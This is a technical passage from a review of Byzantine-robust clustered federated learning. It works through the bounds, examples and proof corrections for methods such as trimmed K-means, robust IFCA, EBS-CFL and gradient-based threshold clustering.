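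The second experiment uses the Yahoo Learning to Rank data, which has 103,174 search queries described by 595 features. Ghosh and colleagues ignore the labels, link queries less than 3.415 apart, and keep the four large groups. They treat the mean of each group as its true model. They split each group into batches of 50 queries, and each batch acts as one machine that reports its mean. Attackers make up 30% of the machines, 80 in all. Each attacker reports the mean of 50 unused queries after adding or subtracting 0.5 in every feature. The clustering starts from random cluster labels.

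Trimmed K-means with the trimmed mean reaches an error of 0.125, against 0.256 for ordinary K-means with the plain mean. According to the abstract, the gain on real data is at least 33%. Replacing the ball with the geometric median alone gives a similar error to trimmed K-means, and Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the extra trimming may be redundant. This test is also favourable, because the true groups are separated by construction through a distance threshold, and the shift of 0.5 in 595 features moves each attacker by about 12, more than three times the linking distance.

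### Later methods for stage two

Ghosh and colleagues left for future work a weaker assumption than sub-Gaussian minimisers and a better initialisation. In *A provable initialization and robust clustering method for general mixture models*, Jana, Fan and Kulkarni (2024) supply both for fixed numbers of clusters and parameters. To compute each centre, their method finds the most central point of a bucket and averages the points nearest to it, so the server needn't know σ. It finds its own starting centres, needs only a lower bound on the smallest cluster's fraction, and tolerates a constant fraction of outliers. For heavy-tailed errors, the share of mislabelled points matches a lower bound up to factors that depend on k.

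The drawback is a long running time, which grows with the square of the number of points and contains a factor of order (k²/γ²)^(k−1), where γ is the smallest cluster's fraction. With five clusters and γ = 0.1, that factor is about 4 × 10¹³, ignoring constants.

*Adversarially robust clustering with optimality guarantees* (Jana, Yang and Kulkarni, 2023) gives a simpler rule that tolerates more attackers. It uses the coordinate-wise median for the centres and Euclidean distance for the labels. The number of outliers can be close to the size of the smallest cluster, so in the example where that cluster has 20 honest machines, the rule could withstand up to 19 attackers. The initial labels must be correct for somewhat more than half of each cluster. After two iterations the mislabelled fraction is about exp(−Δ²/(8σ²)), the best possible rate. Unlike the ϱ of Theorem 2, this fraction falls towards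 zero as the clusters move apart.

The median needs a larger separation in return, of order σ√(d/(γδ)), where the number of attackers is (1 − δ) times the number of honest members in the smallest cluster. With 100 parameters, γ = 0.1 and half as many attackers as honest members in that cluster, this is about 45σ times a constant. Projecting the points onto k dimensions first should replace d with k, though the paper does not work out the details.

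Armacki, Bajovic and colleagues (2022), in *A One-shot Framework for Distributed Clustered Learning in Heterogeneous Environments*, avoid the need for a good start in another way, and skip stage three. Their server clusters the local minimisers and returns the average of each cluster. One of their clustering rules doesn't even need the number of clusters. For strongly convex losses, the squared error has the best possible order once each machine has enough data. With K-means, the threshold on n is of order

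max{M_max, (M_min + √m)²/(M_min Δ²)},

where M_max and M_min are the sizes of the largest and smallest clusters. In the example with clusters of 120, 50 and 20 and Δ = 1, this gives 120 points with the constant set to one. The method has no defence against attackers, because it uses plain averages.

Stage two also exposes each machine's local minimiser to the server. *Robust Federated Clustering under Heterogeneity and Adversaries* (Bravo and Dalleiger, AISTATS 2026) combines robust aggregation at the server with differential privacy, in which each machine adds random noise so that its messages reveal little about any one record. Bravo and Dalleiger prove robustness guarantees and report good clusters after a few rounds of communication, in settings where earlier methods fail. Their algorithm clusters data held by many machines rather than the machines themselves. It could be used for stage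 two if each machine treated its minimiser as its only data point, but the privacy noise would then increase the scatter σ, and the clusters would have to be further apart.

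## Cluster and optimise in turn: Byzantine-robust iterative clustering

Tao and colleagues regroup the machines in every round. They start from the Iterative Federated Clustering Algorithm (IFCA), which has no defence against attackers, and add the median or the trimmed mean. *An Efficient Framework for Clustered Federated Learning* (Ghosh, Yin and colleagues, 2020) introduced IFCA a year after the three-stage algorithm, and three of its four authors had also worked on that earlier algorithm.

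### One round

At the start of a round the server holds k models, w₁ to w_k.

1. The server sends all k models to every machine.
2. Each honest machine computes the average loss of each model on its own data and picks the model with the lowest.
3. It returns the number of that model and the gradient of its own loss there. An attacker returns any number and any vector.
4. The server groups the machines by the numbers they returned and takes the coordinate-wise median or trimmed mean of the gradients in each group.
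5. The server moves each model by a step of size 1/L. If the new model is outside the allowed set, the server replaces it with the nearest point inside.

The simplest case is estimating a mean, where a model w has loss (w − z)² on a data point z. Each machine then picks the model nearest to the average of its data. Both λ and L equal 2, and a single step of size 1/2 moves each model to the median of its group's averages. The method becomes K-means with medians instead of means, which Jana, Yang and Kulkarni studied for clustering.

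In this example, five honest machines need the model 0, three need the model 4, and two attackers join the smaller group.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model before the round | 0.9 | 3.1 |
| Averages of the honest machines | −0.4, −0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 | 3.7, 3.9, 4.2 |
| Averages the attackers imitate | none | 100, 100 |
| New model, median | 0.1 | 4.2 |
| New model, plain mean | 0.06 | 42.36 |

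With the plain mean, the second model ends up so far away that all eight honest machines pick the first in the next round, leaving only attackers in the second cluster.

IFCA also differs from the robust version in how it scales updates. In the variant that Ghosh and colleagues analyse, the server adds up the gradients in a cluster and divides by m, the number of all machines, not by the size of the cluster. A cluster with a tenth of the machines therefore moves about a tenth as far per round, which is why IFCA's proof has the slow contraction factor 1 − pλ/(8L) that *EBS-CFL* inherits. The median and trimmed mean don't shrink with the size of the cluster, so Tao and colleagues recover the single-cluster factor 1 − λ/(λ + L). For λ = 1, L = 4 and p = 0.1, these bounds imply that halving the distance to the best model takes about 220 rounds with IFCA and about three with the robust version.

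### How often an honest machine picks the wrong model

Both papers use the same argument here. Let η² bound the variance of the loss at a single data point. (Earlier, η denoted the step size, which is always 1/L here.) Suppose every model w_j is within ¼√(λ/L)·Δ of its target w_j⋆, and consider an honest machine in cluster 1 with expected loss F₁.

The model w_j of another cluster is at least ¾Δ from w₁⋆, so strong convexity gives

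F₁(w_j) ≥ F₁(w₁⋆) + (9/32)λΔ².

Smoothness limits the loss of the right model:

F₁(w₁) ≤ F₁(w₁⋆) + (1/32)λΔ².

The two expected losses therefore differ by at least λΔ²/4. The machine can pick w_j only if it measures at least one of the two losses wrongly by half that gap, λΔ²/8. It averages over n points, so each measured loss has variance at most η²/n. Chebyshev's inequality says that a random quantity deviates from its mean by t or more with probability at most its variance divided by t². Applying it to both losses gives

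P(the machine picks w_j) ≤ 128η²/(λ²Δ⁴n).

Both papers write c₁ for the constant 128. The fourth power of Δ appears because the gap between the losses grows with Δ² and Chebyshev's inequality squares it.

This bound is loose, partly because it treats the errors in the two losses as if they had nothing in common. The machine measures both on the same data, and much of the noise cancels when it compares them. Bounding the variance of the difference instead gives

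P(the machine picks w_j) ≤ 16V²/(λ²Δ²n),

where V² is the bound on the variance of a single point's gradient that the median theorem assumes anyway. Neither paper takes this route.

The next table compares the bounds for estimating two means that are 1 apart, from data with standard deviation 1. The two models are at −0.25 and 0.75, the worst positions the starting condition allows for targets of 0 and 1. The allowed models range from −0.25 to 1.25, so η² = 8.25.

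| Chance that a machine of the first cluster picks wrongly | n = 100 | n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Bound in the two papers | above 1 (no information) | 26% |
| Bound from the difference of the losses | 16% | 1.6% |
| Exact value for Gaussian data | 0.6% | below 10⁻¹⁴ |

Wrong picks also become rarer as the models improve. At n = 100, the exact chance of a wrong pick falls from 0.6% to about 3 in 10 million by the time both models reach their targets. The proof applies the same bound in every round, so it doesn't use this improvement.

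For linear regression with Gaussian inputs and noise, Ghosh and colleagues prove a bound that falls exponentially in n. For general losses they assume only bounded variance, so Chebyshev's inequality can give a bound of order 1/n at best.

### From wrong picks to the share of outsiders

Two kinds of outsiders can end up in group j: attackers, and honest machines from other clusters. The expected number of misplaced honest machines is at most m times the bound above. Markov's inequality turns this into a statement about the actual number. With probability at least 1 − δ, it is at most

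c₁η²m/(δλ²Δ⁴n).

The proof also needs enough honest machines to pick their correct cluster. If n is large enough, each does so with probability at least one half, so the expected number of correct picks from the smallest cluster is at least pm/2. Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the probability that a sum of independent bounded quantities strays far from its mean, shows that this number rarely falls below pm/4. In a cluster of 20 machines that each pick correctly half the time, the chance that five or fewer do so is 2%. In a cluster of 120, the chance that a quarter or fewer do so is below one in a million. Tao and colleagues therefore require p to be at least of order log N/m, where N is the total number of honest data points.

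Dividing all the outsiders by pm/4 gives the bound on the attacker share in group j, the α_j of the earlier sections:

α_j ≤ 4c₁η²/(pδλ²Δ⁴n) + 4α/p.

The second term is calculated as if every attacker had joined the smallest cluster. The rest of the argument is the same as for a single group. Yin and colleagues bound the aggregation error e of the median or trimmed mean for a group with attacker share α_j, and the recursion for gradient descent then gives an error floor of at most 2e/λ.

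### The two theorems and a missing factor

The theorem for the median has a condition like the one for a single group:

4c₁η²/(pδλ²Δ⁴n) + 4α/p + √(d log(1 + NL̂D)/(m(p/4 − c₁η²/(δλ²Δ⁴n) − α))) + 0.4748·S/√n ≤ 1/2 − ε.

As printed, the theorem then puts the aggregation error at order

C_ε V (α/√n + √(d log(NL̂D)/(pmn)) + S/n).

The honest machines may hold different amounts of data, and n is then the smallest of these amounts. If one honest machine has 25 points and the rest have 100, the α/√n term is twice as large as it would be if all had 100.

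The term α/√n does not follow from the proof. The proof's bounds on the aggregation error and on the new distance to the best model (inequalities 9 and 10 in the paper) both contain 4α/p where the theorem has α. With p = 0.1 that is forty times as much. The notation could be hiding a factor of 1/p, but the sampling term next to it shows p openly. The printed term would also be smaller than the lower bound for known clusters, α/((α + p)√n), by a factor that grows without limit as the smallest cluster shrinks. The median's floor should therefore read, up to constants and logarithms,

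α/(p√n) + √(d/(pmn)) + 1/n,

with the factor 2/λ in front and V still to be multiplied in.

The sampling term is correct. The proof drops the misplaced machines, which leaves m(p/4 − α) where the theorem has pm. Since α is below p/8, this changes the term by a factor of at most √8.

The trimmed mean needs

4c₁η²/(pδλ²Δ⁴n) + 4α/p ≤ β ≤ 1/2 − ε,

and its aggregation error is of order

(vd/ε)(β/√n + 1/√(pmn))√log(NL̂D).

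When β is a constant multiple of α/p, the floor becomes αd/(p√n) + d/√(pmn), again up to constants and logarithms. Here the theorem shows the factor 1/p correctly, but the proof has a small slip in the single-round inequality (number 11), which adds 2e/λ per round instead of the e/L in the median's proof. With λ = 1 and L = 4, iterating the printed inequality would give a floor of 10e. The correct floor is 1.25e, which agrees with the theorem.

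Both floors depend on α, p, n and m in the same way as the lower bound for known clusters, so for a fixed number of parameters d, not knowing the clusters worsens the floors only by constant and logarithmic factors once the conditions hold. The floors still grow faster with d than they should, and Tao and colleagues suggest replacing the coordinate-wise rules with the filters of Zhu and colleagues. Filters would help at smaller d here than in a single group, because with light tails they outperform the coordinate-wise rules once d exceeds roughly one over the attacker share. If attackers make up 1% overall but 10% of the smallest cluster, that threshold falls from 100 parameters to ten.

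Robust aggregation helps even without attackers. A misplaced honest machine sends the gradient of its own loss at another cluster's model, and this gradient can be large however much data the machine has. IFCA's plain average includes it at full size, so a misplaced fraction of order 1/n adds an error of order 1/n to the floor. The median limits the machine's influence to about 1/√n, as it would an attacker's, so the same fraction adds only about 1/n^(3/2).

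### Why the proof allows two attackers and the limit is nineteen

The gap between the condition 4α/p < 1/2 and the general limit α < p comes from two simplifications in the proof.

| How the proof counts the group | Condition on α | Attackers allowed for 20 honest machines |
|---|---|---|
| pm/4 honest members, attackers not counted in the group's size | α < p/8 | 2 |
| pm/4 honest members, attackers counted | α < p/4 | 4 |
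| all pm honest members, attackers counted | α < p | 19 |

The first simplification loses a factor of two and is easy to repair, because attackers who join a group also make it larger. The second loses a factor of four. It is reasonable when honest machines pick the correct group only half the time, but with enough data almost all of them pick correctly, so nearly all pm members join their group. The general theorem cannot give the last row for any finite n, because some machines may always be misplaced and the constant C_ε grows as the share of outsiders approaches one half.

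The median's condition can fail well before the attackers matter, as it did for a single group. With two attackers in the example of 20 honest machines, m(p/4 − α) is only three machines. Even for a model with one parameter, the square-root term is then about 2, four times the whole allowance. With p = 0.1, α = 0.005, 10,000 points per machine, L̂D = 5 and Gaussian derivatives, the condition requires about 12,000 machines, even before accounting for misplaced ones.

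### Starting values, separation and participation

The argument about wrong picks requires every model to start within ¼√(λ/L)·Δ of its target. The factor √(λ/L) is needed because the machines compare losses, not distances. If λ = 1 and L = 100, a model that is off by 0.075Δ in the steepest direction can have the same loss as one that is off by 0.75Δ in the flattest. A radius of Δ/4 is therefore too large, and the condition allows only Δ/40.

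The models must also stay within that radius, which limits the error floor. With λ = 1, L = 4 and Δ = 1, the radius is 0.125, and the recursion keeps a model within it only if the aggregation error e is at most 0.1. Attackers who can cause a larger error may push a model outside the radius, where the bound on wrong picks no longer holds.

Ghosh and colleagues calculate that misplaced machines contribute about 1/(Δ⁴n) to the floor in IFCA. For this to be smaller than Δ, the separation must be at least of order n^(−1/5). A second term similarly requires a separation of at least order m^(−1/6)n^(−1/3). Tao and colleagues copy both requirements without recalculating them for their own floor, which also contains the attackers' term. The requirements are more than sufficient when n is large, because the robust floor shrinks like 1/√n, much faster than n^(−1/5). At n = 10,000, with constants set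 to one, n^(−1/5) is 0.16 and 1/√n is 0.01. If the proof used the tighter bound on wrong picks, a separation of order 1/√n would be enough for fixed k, p and δ. Edge cutting needs the same order, apart from a logarithm.

Nobody has yet shown how to find suitable starting values for this method when attackers take part. Tao and colleagues call the requirement for good starting values strict and suggest that the machines might first send information that the server could use to choose them. Ghosh and colleagues tried random starting values in linear regressions with 1,000 parameters. They counted a trial as successful if at least one of ten starts led to an average error of at most 0.6 noise standard deviations. Success became more likely with a larger separation, more machines and more data. They measured the error against the true models, which a real server doesn't know. The server could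 instead compare the ten results by the losses the machines report, but attackers can falsify those.

Recent work puts more effort into initialisation. *Communication-Efficient Clustered Federated Learning in Non-IID Wireless Networks* (2026) still uses IFCA, but first groups the machines by the similarity of their data. *Robust Clustered Federated Learning for Heterogeneous High-dimensional Data* (2025) uses one extra round of communication to get better starting values for a related alternating method. *The Dynamics of Collapse and Recovery in Clustered Federated Learning* (2026) analyses bad initialisations, in which the same model is the best fit for two clusters.

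Both sets of theorems also assume that every machine takes part in every round. Servers often contact a random subset instead, and Ghosh and colleagues used a tenth of the 200 machines per round in one of their image experiments. This is risky for small clusters. Suppose that ten of 200 machines are attackers, 20 are the honest members of the smallest cluster, and the server contacts 20 machines at random each round. In about one round in nine, the sample contains none of the cluster's honest members. In about one round in thirteen, it contains none of them but at least one attacker, who can then dictate the update of that cluster's model. No aggregation rule can help when a group contains only attackers, so the server would have to skip updates for groups that are too small.

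Without attackers, IFCA also works well in settings its theory doesn't cover. Ghosh and colleagues rotated the MNIST digits by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees to create four clusters and spread them over 2,400 machines with 100 images each. A neural network trained with IFCA reached 95.1% test accuracy, compared with 88.7% for a single shared model and 73.7% for models each trained on one machine's data.

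### One trimming level for every cluster

The trimmed-mean theorem uses the same β in every group, and β must be at least 4α/p, which the smallest cluster determines.

With two attackers and honest clusters of 120, 50 and 20, the rule gives β = 0.4, so the server discards 80% of the numbers in every group. Applied to the largest cluster alone, the rule would give β = 4 × 2/120 = 0.067. The attackers' part of the bound is proportional to β/ε, with ε = 1/2 − β. This ratio is 4 for β = 0.4 and 0.15 for β = 0.067, so the attackers' part of the bound for the largest cluster is about 26 times larger than necessary.

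Accuracy worsens much less than the guarantee does, unless the data are skewed and each machine has few points. For Gaussian gradients, a trimmed mean with β = 0.4 behaves almost like the median, whose standard error is about 25% above the plain mean's. Using a separate β for each group avoids most of the loss, provided each β leaves some room for misplaced honest machines. In their simulations, Tao and colleagues set β = α = 0.05, well below what their theorem requires in any of the settings.

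### Splitting the data into 2T portions

The probability bounds assume that the models in a given round don't depend on the data the machines use in that round. To ensure this, Ghosh and colleagues divide each machine's data into 2T portions for T rounds. In each round a machine uses one fresh portion to pick a model and another to compute the gradient. Ghosh and colleagues keep the portion size n′ = n/(2T) in their bound. Tao and colleagues use the same technique but write n throughout, saying that n and n′ are of the same scale.

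They are of the same scale only if T is treated as a constant. The split adds a factor of √(2T) to the attack and sampling terms of the floor, and the number of rounds T grows with L/λ. The table uses the number of rounds needed to shrink the starting distance 50-fold, according to the formula of Tao and colleagues.

| L/λ | Rounds T | Portions 2T | Attack and sampling terms multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
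| 4 | 20 | 40 | 6.3 |
| 10 | 44 | 88 | 9.4 |
| 100 | 396 | 792 | 28 |

The median's 1/n term grows by the full factor 2T. With L/λ = 4 and p = 0.1, IFCA itself already requires about 1,250 rounds and 2,500 portions, because small clusters converge slowly.

Splitting also fails to give independence if the attackers know the honest machines' data in advance, as the usual definition of a Byzantine machine allows. Such attackers can choose their messages so that the next models suit badly the portion of data each machine will use next. The bound on the aggregation error still holds because it covers all models at once, but the bound on wrong picks no longer applies, since it is proved for a model chosen without knowledge of the data. Tao and colleagues do not specify what the attackers know. Their theorems are unaffected if the honest machines collect fresh data in every round. Against attackers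 who know everything, the proof would need a bound on wrong picks that also holds for all models at once.

Such a bound might make splitting the data unnecessary. The proof could then treat a group's missing members and the outsiders in it as corrupted, and reuse the data as in a single group. Ghosh and colleagues reuse all the data in every round of their experiments and regard splitting as a tool for the proof only.

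### The failure probability over many rounds

The δ in the theorems of Tao and colleagues comes from applying Markov's inequality to the number of misplaced machines in one group in one round. The proof then iterates the one-round inequality over T rounds and states the result for all k clusters with the same δ, without adding up the failure probabilities. With three clusters and 20 rounds there are 60 possible failures, and if each has probability 5%, the sum exceeds one and the proof guarantees nothing about the final models. For an overall failure probability of 5%, each failure must have probability at most 0.05/60. Since δ is in the denominator of the term for misplaced machines, that term grows 60-fold.

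Ghosh and colleagues do this accounting for IFCA. They allow a failure probability of order pλδ/(kL log(mn′)) for each cluster in each round, so that the total over kT events is at most δ. As a result, IFCA's whole floor is proportional to 1/δ, so cutting the failure probability from 5% to 1% makes the bound five times as large. In the robust version, only the term for misplaced machines contains 1/δ, because the bounds for the median and trimmed mean fail with much smaller probability.

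Tao and colleagues call that term negligible because they assume that n is at least a large constant times kη²/(λ²Δ⁴). The required constant depends on p and δ. The table shows how many points each machine needs to keep the term at or below 0.1, for λ = η = V = Δ = 1, L = 4, p = 0.1, three clusters, 20 rounds and a failure probability of 5%.

| Version of the argument | Points per machine |
|---|---|
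| As printed | 1.0 million |
| Failure probability shared among all clusters and rounds | 61 million |
| Data also split into 40 portions | 2.5 billion |
| Markov's inequality replaced by Bernstein's | 4.1 million |
| Wrong picks also bounded through the difference of the losses | 0.5 million |

Each row keeps the changes from the rows above and adds its own. Bernstein's inequality applies because the honest machines pick independently once the models are fixed. It bounds the number of misplaced machines by about twice the expected number plus eight, and the eight matters little when the smallest cluster has hundreds of members. Most of the billions therefore come from the choice of inequality. Even the last row is far more than the method needs for Gaussian data, where 1,000 points per portion make wrong picks practically impossible.

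### Variants from 2025

*EBS-CFL* keeps IFCA's alternation but replaces the median with a comparison against trusted data. The server holds a small clean dataset and uses it to compute a reference update for each cluster. It then computes the cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle) between each machine's update and the reference for the cluster that the machine has chosen. It ignores updates with negative similarity, scales the others to the length of the reference, and averages them with weights proportional to their similarity. An encoding scheme lets the server do this without seeing any single machine's gradient or cluster.

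The convergence theorem has the same form as IFCA's, and its α is unrelated to attackers. The theorem applies to models within a radius proportional to (1/2 − α)Δ of their targets, so α measures how much closer they are than half the separation. IFCA's quarter corresponds to α = 1/4. Lowering α from 1/4 to 0.05 allows starts almost twice as far away, but it makes the term for misplaced machines 25 times as large, because that term contains 1/α². In the experiments, α is instead the parameter of the Dirichlet distribution that divides the data among the machines, and smaller values make the machines' data more different.

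The bound doesn't include the fraction of attackers. The proof assumes that the weights follow a normal distribution with a mean between 0 and 1, although weights are never negative and an attacker would choose its message to get a large weight. It then counts only honest machines, some in the right group and some misplaced. The theorem covers a single round, with failure probability δ. The theorem is therefore a convergence result for weighted IFCA without attackers, and its floor can't be compared with α/(p√n).

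The evidence for EBS-CFL's robustness is experimental. In an image-classification test with 40% attackers and the most uneven data, it ended at 62% accuracy when the attackers flipped labels, against 48% for IFCA. Under an attack designed to defeat cosine similarity, the figures were 61% and 12%. A method that relies on an honest majority in each group could not give a guarantee at 40% attackers, since the limit with two equal clusters is one third. EBS-CFL can go further because the server uses its own data, rather than the majority, to decide which updates count. The server must therefore hold clean data that represent every cluster, including the smallest.

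In *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering*, Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues (2025) rely on trusted data at the server in the same way, but train a single model. They use the loss to separate honest machines from attackers, without knowing how many attackers there are. They bound the gap to the optimum as long as the server and at least one machine are honest.

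## Clustering by gradient distance: a floor that depends on separation

IFCA and its robust version group machines by comparing losses, and both need good starting values. Werner, He and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Personalized and Robust Federated Learning*, compare gradients instead, so their method needs no separate starting model for each cluster. They also prove a bound on the harm that attackers can do, in which the attackers' part of the floor grows with the distance between the honest clusters.

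### A start from which loss-based clustering never recovers

Two honest machines have the losses (x + 0.5)² and (x − 0.5)², which are minimised at −0.5 and 0.5. IFCA starts with models at −1.5 and 0.

| | Loss at −1.5 | Loss at 0 | Gradient at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine 1 | 1 | 0.25 | +1 |
| Machine 2 | 4 | 0.25 | −1 |

Both machines pick the model at 0. Their gradients there average to zero, so the model doesn't move, and neither machine updates the other model. Every later round repeats the first. Moving the model slightly away from 0 doesn't help, because the average gradient at x is 2x, which pulls the model back to 0.

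The example doesn't contradict IFCA's theorem, which requires each model to start within 0.25 of its target when λ = L = 2 and the best models are 1 apart. Here the models start 1 and 0.5 away. Using the median would not help either. With three machines of the first kind and two of the second, it moves the shared model to −0.5. The two machines of the second kind have a loss of 1 there, which is lower than their loss of 4 at the unused model, so they never get a model of their own.

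The gradients of the two machines differ by 2 at every x, so a method that compares gradients can tell the machines apart wherever it starts.

### Threshold clustering

Suppose that each of m machines sends one point, such as a gradient, and we want the centre of one cluster. Threshold clustering starts from a guess v and draws a ball of radius τ around it. Points inside the ball keep their value, and v replaces every point outside. The new centre is the average of all m values, which is the same as

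v_new = v + (1/m) Σ (z_j − v),

where the sum covers only the points z_j inside the ball. The server or machine repeats this step several times. If few points lie near v, the centre moves only a little, which limits the damage from a bad guess.

In a one-dimensional example, five honest machines send −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. Four honest machines from another cluster send values near 10, and there is one attacker. The first guess is v = 1 and the radius is 2.5. If the attacker is far away, half of the points lie in the ball, and each step halves the distance to the true centre: 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on. This is where the centre settles for different attacks:

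| Attacker's value | Final centre |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.50 |
| 3.1 | 0 |
| 100 | 0 |

An attacker inside the ball pulls the centre in proportion to its distance from the centre, and an attacker outside has no effect. The most harmful position is therefore just inside the edge. An attacker at 3 is at the edge, exactly 2.5 from the final centre of 0.5. An attacker at 3.1 starts inside the ball, but the honest points pull the centre towards 0 and the attacker falls outside after two steps.

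### The three terms of the bound

Theorem 3.1 of Werner and colleagues bounds the expected squared distance between the final centre and the true mean of machine i's cluster. Up to constants, it is at most

σ²/n_i + σ³/Δ + β_iσΔ.

Some of these symbols mean something different from before. σ² is the variance of one machine's point, summed over all coordinates, and n_i is the number of honest machines in the cluster, not of data points. β_i is the fraction of all machines that are attackers, not a trimming level, so it corresponds to α. δ_i = n_i/m is the cluster's share of all machines and corresponds to p_j. Δ is the distance between the means of the points in different clusters.

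The theorem requires Δ to be at least of order σ/δ_i, β_i to be at most a small constant times δ_i, and the radius to be of order √(δ_iσΔ). The first guess must be about as close to the true mean as an honest point is, so a machine can use its own gradient. If δ_i = 0.1 and Δ = 10σ, the theorem requires roughly 45 steps.

The first term is the ordinary error of averaging n_i points, which would remain even if the server knew the clusters. The second arises because the server doesn't know them. A machine from another cluster falls in the ball with probability of order σ²/Δ², and the squared radius is of order σΔ, so their product is of order σ³/Δ. Adding machines to the cluster doesn't reduce this term.

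The third term, the attackers' fraction times the squared radius, grows with Δ because the radius does. Werner and colleagues base the radius on √(σΔ), the geometric mean of the scatter and the separation, so that the ball is wide enough to hold the cluster's own members, which scatter by σ. With a large Δ the ball may also take in many outsiders, which they accept because each step moves the centre only in proportion to the fraction of points inside. If the second cluster in the example were near 40 instead of 10, the radius would double to 5, and an attacker at 6 could move the centre to 1.

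The algorithm's error does grow with Δ at this radius. If the ball contains all honest members, attackers at its edge shift the centre by (β_i/δ_i)τ. The squared shift is (β_i/δ_i)·β_iσΔ, which is smaller than the theorem's term only by the factor β_i/δ_i.

The next table applies the bound to the earlier example of 200 machines, ten of them attackers, with honest clusters of 120, 50 and 20. It gives the bound for the cluster of 20, with all constants set to one and each machine averaging 100 one-parameter gradients, so σ = 0.1.

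| Separation Δ | σ²/n_i | σ³/Δ | β_iσΔ | Square root of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0005 | 0.0010 | 0.005 | 0.081 |
| 4 | 0.0005 | 0.0003 | 0.020 | 0.144 |
| 16 | 0.0005 | 0.0001 | 0.080 | 0.284 |

A machine that uses only its own data has an error of 0.1, and the bound is above that once the clusters are about 2 apart. The trimmed-mean floor for the same cluster was 0.056 and doesn't depend on the separation once the grouping is correct.

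More data per machine also helps less than it does with the median or the trimmed mean. Since σ shrinks like 1/√n, the attackers' part of the distance shrinks like n^(−1/4). Going from 100 to 10,000 points per machine cuts it by a factor of 3.2, compared with 10 for the trimmed mean.

At the smallest separation the theorem allows, Δ = σ/δ_i, the attackers' term is β_iσ²/δ_i, or σ√(β_i/δ_i) as a distance. This has the same order as the unavoidable error for heavy-tailed gradients when the clusters are known. Threshold clustering therefore achieves the best possible order at that separation, and the gap grows with √Δ as the separation increases.

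Two steps in the proof omit factors that depend on the cluster. The proof treats the sum of a geometric series as a constant, but the sum can reach 2/δ_i. An earlier factor of δ_i cancels this in the first and third terms, but the second term should be σ³/(δ_iΔ). This correction raises the bound in the first row of the table from 0.081 to about 0.12. The proof also treats the points as independent of the current centre, which would require fresh data for each of the roughly 45 steps. Werner and colleagues say that resampling changes the bound by a constant factor, but the number of steps grows as δ_i shrinks.

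### The lower bound has no attackers in it

Theorem 3.2 says that for any algorithm there are two clusters, at least Δ apart and with variance at most σ², for which the expected squared error is at least of order

σ⁴/Δ² + σ²/n_i.

The first term comes from two situations that look the same. Suppose σ = 1 and Δ = 4. In the first situation, machines in the first cluster send 4.47 with probability 0.053 and 0 otherwise, while machines in the second cluster send 0 with probability 0.053 and 4.47 otherwise. In the second situation, the first cluster always sends 0 and the second always sends 4.47. If the clusters are the same size, half of all messages are 4.47 in both situations. The first cluster's mean is 0.236 in the first situation and 0 in the second, so any estimate of it is wrong by at least 0.118 in one of them.

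Having to find the clusters thus adds σ³/Δ to the upper bound and σ⁴/Δ² to the lower bound. At Δ = 10σ these terms differ by a factor of ten. Werner and colleagues call their method near-optimal based on these bounds, but every machine in the lower-bound construction is honest. The theorem therefore doesn't show how much harm from attackers is unavoidable, or whether that harm has to grow with Δ.

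The floor probably doesn't have to depend on the separation Δ. A ball of smaller radius τ cuts off more honest points, which shifts the centre by up to about σ²/τ, while a larger ball lets attackers shift it by (β_i/δ_i)τ. The two shifts are equal at τ = σ√(δ_i/β_i), where each is σ√(β_i/δ_i), or 0.071 in the example at any separation. This rough calculation assumes that few machines from other clusters land in the ball, which holds if Δ is well above σ/√β_i. Choosing this radius requires knowing the attacker fraction. Werner and colleagues do not analyse this choice.

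### From clustering to optimisation

The full algorithm, Federated-Clustering, needs no server, and every machine keeps its own model. In each round, machine i sends its model to all the others, and they return their gradients at that model. Machine i runs threshold clustering on these gradients, starting from its own gradient, and takes a step along the resulting centre.

Each machine gathers its own set of gradients, so, unlike in IFCA, an attacker does not have to choose one cluster. It receives a separate request from every machine and can answer each one with a gradient at the edge of that machine's ball. All αm attackers can therefore act in every cluster, including the smallest, in the same round.

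The analysis needs gradients to be similar within a cluster and different between clusters. Let f_i be machine i's loss and f̄_i the average loss in its cluster. Werner and colleagues assume that for all models x,

‖∇f_i(x) − ∇f̄_i(x)‖² ≤ A²‖∇f̄_i(x)‖²,

and that for any machine j in another cluster,

‖∇f_i(x) − ∇f_j(x)‖² ≥ Δ² − D²‖∇f_i(x)‖².

The first condition lets gradients within a cluster differ, but they must agree where the cluster's average gradient is zero, so all members have the same best model. The second requires the gradients of other clusters to be at least Δ away at that point but allows smaller gaps elsewhere.

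Lemma 1 shows that both conditions hold if the losses are L-smooth and λ-strongly convex and the members of each cluster have the same minimiser. The constants are A = 2L/λ and D² = 2(1 + (L/λ)²), and Δ is 1/√2 times the length of another cluster's gradient at machine i's best model. The lemma uses the largest such gradient over the other clusters, but it should use the smallest to cover all of them, as the last line of the proof implies. By strong convexity, each gradient's length is at least λ times the distance between machine i's best model and the other cluster's, so well-separated models give well-separated gradients.

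These constants can make the required separation very large. The optimisation theorem requires Δ to be at least of order max(1, A⁴)·max(1, D²)·σ/δ_i, where σ here is the standard deviation of a single data point's gradient. For λ = 1 and L = 4, A⁴ is 4,096 and D² is 34, so a cluster with a tenth of the machines needs a separation of about 1.4 million σ. If all members of a cluster have identical losses, A is zero and the requirement drops to 340σ.

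### The floor that remains

Theorem 3.3 covers smooth losses, convex or not, and seems to have no floor. After T rounds, the average squared gradient norm at machine i's models is at most of order

√(max(1, A²)(σ²/n_i + σ³/Δ + β_iσΔ)/T),

which tends to zero as T grows. But the theorem also requires each machine to use a batch of fresh data points whose size |B| grows in proportion to T. A hundred times as many rounds therefore takes 10,000 times as much data.

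With a fixed batch, the proof gives a bound with two parts. One shrinks like 1/T, and the other stays:

max(1, A²)(ρ²/n_i + ρ³/Δ + β_iρΔ), where ρ² = σ²/|B|.

This is the clustering error with the variance of a batch in place of the variance of a point. For a strongly convex loss, the distance from the best model is at most the gradient norm divided by λ. The last column of the table above therefore also gives the floor on the distance for batches of 100, if λ = 1 and A ≤ 1. With A = 8, the bound is eight times as large. Halving the attackers' part requires a batch 16 times as large on each machine.

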